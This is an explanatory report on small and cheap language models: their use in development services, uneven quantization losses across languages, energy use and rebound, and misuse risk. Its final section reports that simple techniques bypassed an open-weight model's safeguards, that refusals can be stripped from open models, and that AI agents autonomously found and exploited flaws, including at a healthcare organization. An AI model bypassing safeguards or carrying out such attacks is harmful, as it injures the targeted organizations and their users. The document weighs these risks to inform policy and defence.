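PROMPTS is the only one of the five that runs on a small language model, UlizaLlama, which is a Swahili adaptation of Meta's open-weight Llama. The trial compared women who had access to PROMPTS with women who did not, so it measured the effect of the whole service. The World Bank does not link the result to UlizaLlama in particular. It also reports that more than 3 million people have enrolled, but that figure does not show whether they benefited.

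In the Rori trial, students had two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months and gained a year's worth of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 per student. Rori combines scripted lessons with a large model, so the trial shows that a service can be cheap and effective without a small model. Neither trial shows whether a stronger model would have helped more.

Nuru and Cough Against TB run on small models, but they pick a label instead of writing text, so they are easier to test than a chatbot, which can fail in many more ways. The tuberculosis result is incomplete because it leaves out how many healthy people the tool flagged. The evidence for Ask Viamo Anything is weaker. Its users went from one round of conversation to about five after using it five to ten times, but people who found it useless had probably stopped calling by then.

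These services have little in common technically because the World Bank uses "small" to mean a model with few parameters, a model built for one task, or a large model that people can reach from a basic phone. The success of a service labelled "small" is therefore not always evidence for small language models.

### Barriers other than price

"Technology itself is no longer the biggest bottleneck", according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. Businesses still name cost and lack of knowledge as main reasons for not adopting AI, but much of the cost of using AI comes from things other than the model.

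Fewer than half of people in low-income countries have electricity. In 2024, a fixed broadband plan with 5 GB of data cost 29% of monthly income there, compared with less than 3% in high-income countries. Cutting the price of an answer from a cent to a tenth of a cent makes little difference to a household that can't afford the connection. The World Bank counts 3.4 billion people without mobile internet, of whom 3.1 billion live within range of a signal.

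A model that runs offline works without a constant connection but requires a better device. According to the World Bank's rough guide, models with up to 10 billion parameters need 2 to 20 GB of memory, far more than a basic phone has. People with the least equipment therefore depend on large models in the cloud, which they reach by text or voice call. Offline language models mainly help people who have a good phone or laptop but a poor or expensive connection.

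A tool can also fail because of conditions that its developers never considered. Google Health ran into problems that a cheaper model would not have solved when it tried out a system that screens patients for diabetic eye disease. The lighting in the clinics caused the system to reject more than a fifth of the photos that nurses took. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours.

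Users need skills too. Weak schooling limits what a text chatbot can offer in sub-Saharan Africa, where 89% of 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Voice services don't require reading, but users still have to judge the advice. In Kenya, a WhatsApp assistant advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, and only businesses that were already doing well benefited. Their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. Running a local model takes skill even in rich countries. Raffel's examples include working out which models fit on a given computer, deciding whether to use a quantized version, and finding software that supports it.

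Language coverage is harder to fix through lower prices. The World Economic Forum's *What is a small language model* reports that most chatbots are trained on about 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French. Training on more text can improve a model, but someone has to collect that text, and its eventual users may be too poor to repay the cost. The World Bank therefore sees a role for governments, which can release their own data and help developers get computing power. India, for example, supplied a domestic company with the chips to train a local-language model.

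Speakers of a language may also have good reasons to withhold their data. Tanner and Kerry describe how Te Hiku Media, a non-profit radio station in New Zealand, turned down an offer of $45 an hour from an American company that wanted its annotated Māori recordings. The station wanted Māori people, not outside companies, to profit from their language. In Brazil, researchers paused work on a writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language, after concerns arose about exposing the language and culture online. Even with cheaper models, a community that withholds its data keeps control of it but may go without useful tools.

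### The same service or a weaker one

The World Bank says small AI is less capable than large AI, especially on complex or open-ended tasks. Small models also fail more often in situations unlike those in their training data. A specialized small model can be an exception, but only within its specialty. For example, one beat a far larger model at flagging hate speech on Nigerian Twitter.

A farmer with no adviser nearby clearly gains from a decent diagnosis, whatever richer farmers have. But helping poorer users does not necessarily close the gap, because the performance effect gives richer users a better model at the same time.

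Raffel expects this difference to matter less once local models are "good enough" for most work. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, already scores about as high as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a composite of tests. It runs at a useful speed on a MacBook Pro, which is encouraging for office workers in rich countries, but few people in low-income countries can afford such a laptop.

How good a model needs to be also depends on the stakes. The World Bank recommends a much higher standard for disease screening than for everyday tasks. A weak model does the most harm where no doctor or teacher is around to catch its mistakes, and small AI is meant for such places. But people there may have no better source of help, so too high a standard could leave them with nothing.

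### Uneven losses across languages

Quantization can reduce a model's performance more in some languages than in others. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Marchisio and colleagues connect this to the "low-resource double bind". Ahia and colleagues used that term in 2021 to describe how languages with little digital text are often spoken where computing power is scarce. Speakers of these languages are therefore more likely to need a compressed model, and the model was probably worse in their language even before compression.

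Marchisio and colleagues quantized four multilingual models, with 8 to 103 billion parameters, and tested them in up to 23 languages. Performance fell most in languages that have little training text or use non-Latin scripts. In some cases quantization improved the results.

*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B translated into English, a common 4-bit method lowered its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 0.3 points for French, 1.5 for Japanese, 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam. This method produced the sharpest contrast, but in general, the worse a language scored at full precision, the more it lost. One possible explanation is that small rounding errors more often change a model's answers in languages it handles poorly.

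In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used GPTQ to compress models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits. Perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports a contrary result for a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Calibrating on English text did not lower the model's scores disproportionately in other languages, and calibrating on text in those languages brought no significant improvement.

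Size may explain part of the disagreement, since a large model may have more capacity to absorb rounding errors. If so, the reassuring result may not apply to the smaller models that people with cheap devices can run. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 GB for its weights alone, too much for even the best consumer graphics card. The benchmark may also have missed some of the damage. Human raters employed by Marchisio and colleagues found that quantized models' writing became less natural in other languages than in English.

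Another proposed cause is the calibration text, which is often in English and so may fail to protect weights that matter for Swahili. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in English, French, Swahili, Chinese and isiXhosa, and a mixture of languages. Non-English and mixed samples gave perplexity up to 3.52 points lower than English alone. Changing the sample takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying even though it didn't help the 70-billion-parameter model.

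Thomas instead repairs the model after quantization by adding a small correction for each language. If *x* is the input to a layer and *Ŵ* its quantized weights, the layer's output for language *ℓ* becomes

$$y = \hat{W}x + B_\ell A_\ell x$$

The matrices *A* and *B* are very thin, so each language adds only 0.12% more parameters, and training takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the correction closed 70% to 83% of the perplexity gap for languages in non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the accuracy gap on a multilingual knowledge test. Thomas traces this difference to where the damage occurs. Errors in the Llama model arise in early layers and spread through later ones, which makes them hard to correct locally, while those in the Qwen model arise later and are easier to fix. A repaired model may therefore write fluently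 in a language and still get more facts wrong in it, which users would find hard to notice.

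## Whether efficient models reduce energy use

Supporters of cheaper models expect them to save electricity as well as money, but wider access also means more use. The electricity that a model consumes over its lifetime is

$$E = N \times u + T$$

where *N* is the number of uses, *u* the energy per use and *T* the energy for training. A smaller or compressed model lowers *u*. It can also raise *N*, because people use a cheap service more, and *T*, because methods such as distillation involve extra training.

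If a company spends 10 megawatt-hours training a student model that saves 0.1 watt-hours per answer, the model must produce 100 million answers to save as much energy as its training used. A popular chatbot soon reaches that number, but a tool with a few thousand users may never reach it.

### What determines the energy per use

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter used, according to *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026). A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. For example, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion, so it needs roughly 6 billion operations per token instead of 70 billion. All 35 billion parameters still have to fit in memory.

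Energy use falls more slowly than model size, because a processor that serves one user spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Providers reduce the fetching per request by batching, or answering many requests together. One read of the parameters then serves the whole batch, but each request still needs its own KV cache. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) combines parameter and cache reads into "active bytes", the data that the processor must read per useful token.

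Batching changes how much quantization saves. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, and suppose each request has a KV cache of 1 GB. The processor then has to read the following amounts per token:

| Precision of the parameters | One request at a time | 32 requests together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 15 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 1.1 GB |

Quantization cuts the amount of data read from memory by 70% for a single user but by only 23% for the batch. These percentages are only a rough guide to the electricity saved, because energy use also depends on how long the processor takes. A provider can use the freed memory to serve bigger batches, which would increase the saving.

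Answer length also affects energy use. Tests at the University of Michigan (2026) found that wordier models tend to use more energy. Energy per token can be a misleading measure. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found on two types of Nvidia processor that longer answers can lower the energy per token, because they spread fixed energy use over more tokens, while raising the energy per request.

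### Measured figures and what they count

Google measured its Gemini assistant's energy use across its own data centres and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the computers that host them 0.06 Wh, and idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh. Cooling and other overhead used the remaining 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, outside networks and users' own devices.

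When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, their energy estimate fell to 0.10 Wh. They also collected others' figures, which vary widely.

| Model or product | Energy per prompt or response | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, broad count | 0.24 Wh | Chips, host computers, idle machines, overhead |
| Gemini, narrow count | 0.10 Wh | Chips in the most efficient data centres |
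| ChatGPT (2025) | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI gave no details |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | About 0.3 Wh | Chips |
| BLOOM (2022) | 4 Wh | Chips, processor and memory, one request at a time |

Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total energy consumption, because 0.24 Wh is the median per prompt and the total depends on the mean. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of very demanding prompts pull the mean up, but the energy those prompts use is still part of the total.

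The median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold gain to better models and a 1.4-fold gain to keeping machines busier. They list quantization, distillation into smaller models, and mixture-of-experts designs among the likely causes, but do not separate the contribution of each. They calculate the median by ranking models by average energy per prompt and taking the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. Moving most users to a smaller model could therefore lower the median sharply even if demanding prompts used as much energy as before. The 33-fold fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, which is a high starting point.

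Independent benchmarks make it easier to compare models. According to Hugging Face, AI Energy Score, a project led by its researcher Sasha Luccioni, runs every model on the same type of Nvidia chip and counts only the chip's energy. It also handles one request at a time, which Elsworth and colleagues consider unrepresentative of a busy service. Two sets of measurements for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differ sixfold, at about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. A sixfold difference between two models may therefore be due more to the test conditions than to the models.

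In experiments that UNESCO published with University College London in 2025, quantization (a form of compression) and better prompts together cut energy use by up to 75% without loss of accuracy. Workplace Insight's *Small changes to AI LLMs could cut energy use by 90 percent* gives the separate savings as up to 44% for compression and more than 50% for shorter prompts and answers. Combined, these leave about 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 of the original energy, so shorter text contributed at least as much as compression. According to Sustainable Brands' *Practical Changes Could Reduce AI Resource Use Up to 90%*, the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which was already a fairly small model.

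UNESCO found larger energy savings, of up to 90%, when small specialized models replaced a large general one for repetitive work such as translation and summarization. These are the best results for narrow tasks, so an organization that replaced its general assistant with a small model might not save as much.

### Reasoning and repeated attempts

Reasoning models can cancel such savings. In AI Energy Score tests reported by Fortune (2025), they used on average 30 times more power to answer 1,000 prompts than models without reasoning or with it switched off. If a provider cut the energy used per token to a tenth, and switching to reasoning then multiplied the energy per answer by 30, each answer would use three times as much energy as before both changes.

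Benchmarks that measure energy show the same trade-off within a single model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that letting models write longer outputs recovered substantial capability but used up to 6.1 times the energy. Tokens late in an answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones, probably in part because the KV cache had grown. A small model that normally uses a fifth of a large model's energy per answer would lose its advantage if it needed 6.1 times its usual energy to match the large model's quality. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* found that extra reasoning beyond some length may not improve accuracy.

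Repeated attempts add up in a similar way. If each attempt uses energy *u*, checking it uses *c*, and it succeeds with probability *p*, the average energy per correct answer is

$$\frac{u + c}{p}$$

Suppose a large model uses 1 unit of energy per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a small one uses 0.2 units. If checking an answer uses no energy, the small model uses less energy per correct answer as long as it succeeds more than 18% of the time. If each check uses 0.3 units, perhaps because another model reads the answer, the small model must succeed more than 35% of the time to use less energy per correct answer.

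The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that lacks the knowledge or skill for a task will tend to fail again, so retries waste energy. Passing failures to the large model after one attempt may be better. If the small model succeeds 70% of the time and checking uses no energy, this takes 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 units of energy on average, half of what the large model would use alone.

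### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency can prompt extra use that cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, draws on work by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) to distinguish two forms. In a direct rebound, people use an AI system more because it has become more efficient. In an indirect rebound, they spend the time or money it saves on something else that consumes resources, as when a company spends its savings on software on business flights. Luccioni and colleagues also link the size of these effects to commercial incentives, since AI companies profit from finding new uses for cheaper computing.

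The idea that efficiency can increase consumption comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who studied British coal in 1865. Better steam engines made coal power cheaper, so industry found more uses for it. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his conclusion: "As a rule, new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption." Total consumption rises only if use grows faster than the energy per use falls. Slower growth in use is a partial rebound, which still leaves a saving, but writers on AI often call that a "Jevons paradox" too.

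How strongly use responds to price determines which of these happens. Suppose that the price and the energy per use both fall to a tenth, and that use varies as price to the power of −*e*. The number *e* is the price elasticity of demand. Use then grows by a factor of 10^*e*, and total energy, leaving out training, becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.1^{-e} = 0.1^{\,1-e}$$

times its former level. The values of *e* below are illustrations.

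| *e* | Number of uses | Total energy compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 1 |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | 2.0 |

By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American AI output grew 21-fold a year while its unit cost fell ninefold. If lower cost had caused all of the growth, *e* would be about 1.4. But better models, growing familiarity and heavy investment also raised output, so the response to price alone was probably weaker. This response also differs between tasks. An office with a fixed number of benefit claims to sort would keep most of the saving because it has little reason to use the model more, but a programmer whose coding agent becomes ten times cheaper may leave it running overnight.

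Energy per use does not have to fall with price, since price cuts driven by competition save no electricity. If the price fell to a tenth but the energy per use only to a half, total energy use would rise by about 58% even at an *e* of 0.5. Users of free chatbots see no price cut, but lower costs can still increase use by letting the provider raise usage limits or add AI answers that users did not request to a search engine.

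*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times as efficient, energy use would probably not fall, because the gains would go to deeper reasoning and larger deployments. This forecast depends on people finding more computation worth buying as its price falls. That is more plausible for research and programming, where extra reasoning can keep improving the result, than for translating a short message.

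### Comparison with data-centre demand

Efficiency has not stopped data centres' total electricity demand from growing. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expected them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported a newer IEA projection of roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

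Electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, although the IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If these centres had run only the same kinds of tasks, each using a tenth of the energy, 50% more electricity would have covered 15 times as many tasks. Major providers reported only three times as many active users, so the rest of the increase must have come from more use per person, heavier tasks or training.

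Tasks heavier than simple text queries probably account for much of AI's energy use. The IEA calculates that answering all of the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Video generation, reasoning and agents that work through many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Replacing a large chatbot with a small one for short questions would therefore make little difference to the total. Small models could save much more if they can take over some of an agent's steps.

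Some researchers cite the growth in demand as a sign of rebound. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) contrasts Google's 33-fold gain with the company's own warning that rising energy demand may make emissions harder to cut. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that economic growth from AI may cancel the efficiency gains entirely. Both concerns are reasonable, but a rising total doesn't show how much of the increase efficiency caused. With less efficient models, demand might have grown faster, or stalled because few people could afford them.

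Shortages make the totals even harder to interpret. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027, and data centres also wait for grid connections. While computing power is scarce, a provider that switches to a smaller model can use the freed chips to serve other customers. The chips keep drawing power, so the provider produces more answers with about the same amount of electricity.

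Data-centre energy figures also include storage, video streaming and other ordinary computing, but leave out phones and laptops. When someone moves a task from a cloud service to a model on a phone, the figures no longer include the task's energy use, which shows up only in a household's electricity bill. The phone doesn't need data-centre cooling, but it usually handles one request at a time, so it can't save energy by batching requests.

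## What cheap models change for misuse

When a task moves from a cloud service to someone's own laptop, the provider no longer sees it. This privacy protects both patients who ask about symptoms and fraudsters. But fraudsters had other tools before language models existed, so the effect of a cheap model depends on how much it adds to those tools.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two outcomes:

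$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{expected harm with the model} - \text{expected harm without it}$$

Without a particular model, people can still use spam software, hired writers, commercial chatbots and any model already available to download. If ten similar open-weight models are available, an eleventh adds almost nothing to what people can do, even though the eleven together may have added a great deal. Each developer can therefore correctly claim that its own release changed little.

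Some misuse depends mainly on volume. Fraud, disinformation and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) work by reaching many people in the hope that a few respond. One more message is worth sending if

$$p \times g > c$$

where *p* is the chance that it works, *g* is what the sender gains if it does, and *c* is the cost of writing and sending it. Suppose one message in 100,000 brings in $1,000. An average message is then worth one cent, so it makes no sense to pay someone a dollar to write it. If a model writes it for a tenth of a cent, the scheme makes a profit. A further price cut to a hundredth of a cent changes little, because the profit only rises from 0.9 to 0.99 cents per message. By that stage the sender's main problems are getting past spam filters and collecting the money. A model can also raise *p* by writing more convincingly, or in the victim's own language.

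Other misuse, such as finding unknown flaws in well-tested software or giving expert help with a dangerous pathogen, depends mainly on capability. A weak model is no use for these tasks, however cheap it is. The risk depends on how soon open-weight models gain abilities that only the best closed models had, which is the access effect applied to attackers.

An attacker can sometimes make up for a model's limited capability by making many attempts, if they can check automatically whether each one worked. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). Repeated attempts don't help if the model can't do the task at all.

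### Fraud and disinformation on ordinary hardware

Puri's leaderboard study found that models of a given ability had shrunk about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated how much computing power several high-volume campaigns would need. Puri broke each campaign into texts, images and audio clips, measured the computing power needed to produce each on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and added up the results.

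| Campaign | Real case that set the scale | What Puri simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | A network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit | About 65,000 posts over two weeks |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate a relative | A live conversation with replies within one or two seconds |
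| Fake nude images | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | About 100,000 images |

Message length and model size were uncertain, so Puri ran the calculation many times with random values for them and kept the middle 95% of the results. Puri then widened the range tenfold in each direction to allow for steps the calculation left out, such as researching victims, and for more efficient software. A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could supply enough computing power for much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would cover the highest estimates.

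A rough calculation for the Brexit case gives a similar answer. At 50 to 100 tokens each, 65,000 posts come to 3.3 to 6.5 million tokens. A laptop that writes 20 tokens per second would finish them in two to four days. Renting a model for the same work would cost less than $5 at the average price American businesses paid in September 2026, so an even cheaper model would save little. The main advantage of a local model is that no provider can notice the campaign and close the account. The sender would still have to create 13,000 social-media accounts and keep them open.

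These estimates cover the cost of running a campaign with AI, not the harm that AI adds. Neither the Ubiquiti fraud nor the Brexit accounts used modern language models. Puri writes that the Brexit campaign is thought to have influenced the vote, but the number of posts can't establish that. For the email fraud, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, and breaking into those may be harder than writing the messages.

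### Whether small models are convincing enough

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out such campaigns. The most direct evidence for language models comes from an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). According to Puri, they found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. The experiment tested only single messages, so the result may not hold for a long exchange with a suspicious victim.

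Tiny models can also produce convincing faces and voices. In one experiment Puri cites, people recognized fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters about 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. In another, people detected artificial voices at about the same rate, and some of the models that produced those voices had fewer than 10 million parameters.

The evidence on phishing is weaker. Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that emails written by Claude 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, were as persuasive as those written by human experts. Puri argues that small open models can probably do the same, since several with fewer than 32 billion parameters have overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots. But that ranking is based on users' votes for the answers they prefer in ordinary chats, so it is weak evidence of how well a model deceives people.

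Crime statistics rarely record which model was used. SlashNext, a security company, reported a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. Chatbots were spreading quickly then and may have contributed, but the rise may have other causes, and the figure doesn't separate small models from large ones. Insurance claims better show which kinds of misuse cost money. The cyber insurer Resilience reports in *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026) that AI has increased its clients' losses mainly by speeding up social engineering, meaning attacks that deceive people rather than machines.

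DeepNude is one of the few cases in which the model is known. It was a variant of pix2pix, a light image model that runs on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared elsewhere after the original page closed. Puri reports that clones still contribute to sexual extortion. This is strong evidence that a small, freely available model can do lasting harm, but it concerns images, which people previously had to edit slowly by hand. Text is different because anyone can already write a threatening email without a model.

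Known cases of misuse more often involve closed models, partly because their providers can detect it. In September 2025, for instance, Anthropic stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its Claude Code agent for an estimated 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable expertise and computing resources. The lack of known cases with small local models may therefore mean that criminals seldom use them or that investigators seldom find out.

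### How quickly hacking skills reach open-weight models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from its rival DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with over ten years' experience.

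| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs in each row are for tasks that both models solved every time, at the developers' advertised prices. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months earlier. AISI trusts this comparison less because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack.

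AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. That figure comes from different tests than AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

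The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but was well behind the strongest closed models. On a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran an 8-bit version, apparently the one Z.ai itself serves, and found no significant loss on two science and mathematics tests.

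CAISI also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the result is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of its ability to help someone make a weapon. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so these tests give a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused.

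### Cheap and open, but not small

The models in these tests are far too large for a laptop. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has roughly 743 billion parameters, according to Resilience, and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. At full precision it takes 1.5 terabytes of memory. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 372 GB, more than eleven times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the lighter "Flash" version has 320 billion parameters, which take 160 GB at 4 bits each.

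Most attackers would therefore have to rent the model or the hardware, which gives hosting companies a chance to notice them, though in practice the companies may not take it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox web browser in a closed test environment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes repairs to its code before users receive them, and the model used these repairs to find the flaws. It built working attacks on all six versions released between mid-September and late October 2026. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no hosting company's safeguards stopped them.

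Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project, including experiments and the test environment, cost more than $100,000, or over $16,000 per version. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack. The $1,000 figure matters more if one skilled group does the preparation and shares it, because others then pay only for the attack itself.

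AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result the company had seen from an openly available model. An attacker who needs to breach a particular target could not count on a model that failed ten of the scenarios, but one who will accept any victim can move on to the next.

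Resilience argues that people worry about the wrong models. The compressed 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is a 17 GB file that runs on a laptop without an internet connection. In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Opus 4.8 on an index of agentic work, meaning tasks in which a model plans and carries out many steps. It writes only 15 to 30 tokens per second, but Resilience points out that an attacker can leave it running overnight and retry for the price of electricity.

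This weakens but doesn't break the link between high capability and large hardware. The index covers agentic work in general, and a model can be good at following a plan without being able to find a new flaw in a browser. Repeated failures against a real target may also alert its defenders. Resilience sells insurance against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

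By late 2026, evidence from real attacks matched some of these test results. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software frameworks that let a model plan and carry out an attack by itself. These frameworks were originally built for organizations to test their own defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

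The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new. It also found that the tools inside the frameworks offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The frameworks still gave attackers an advantage by working faster, searching more thoroughly, learning from failures at once and costing little to run at scale. The NCSC thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

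On this account, the autumn attacks resembled phishing more than the discovery of new flaws. Many organizations had left known weaknesses open for years and escaped attack because nobody had found it worthwhile to look for them. Cheaper attacks make even low-value targets worth trying. The added risk is large for those organizations and small for the ones that had already fixed their systems.

The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. One of its analysts, Eric Loui, told a conference that even older open models such as DeepSeek's become powerful hacking tools when skilled people combine them with the right software. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. The attacker still had to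 choose the target and supply the software.

Neither news report gives a number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. The timing is also uncertain. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase to September. Victims often take weeks to discover and report an attack, which may explain the difference. It is also unclear how much open weights contributed to the rise, because the attackers used both open models and resold access to closed ones.

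### Replies to the warnings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build complex exploits by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model now had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models.

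Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought the danger was exaggerated. In an essay published before the worst of the autumn's news, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, and that a leak would have sped up an existing rise in attacks. As evidence, Lambert noted that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

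Widely used software then had a run of serious flaws that people in the industry called "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability without predicting disaster. The NCSC's account a few weeks later fits Lambert's idea of acceleration. But a few months is a short test, and acceleration can still do harm, for example to a hospital that is attacked two years sooner than expected.

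Part of Lambert's case is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, an attacker would also have to get people to visit a harmful website. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* adds that attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. It also says that building the exploit used to be the step most limited by a shortage of experts, an obstacle that frontier models have largely removed. Attackers who could already manage the other steps therefore gain the most, while complete beginners gain less unless a ready-made framework handles those steps too.

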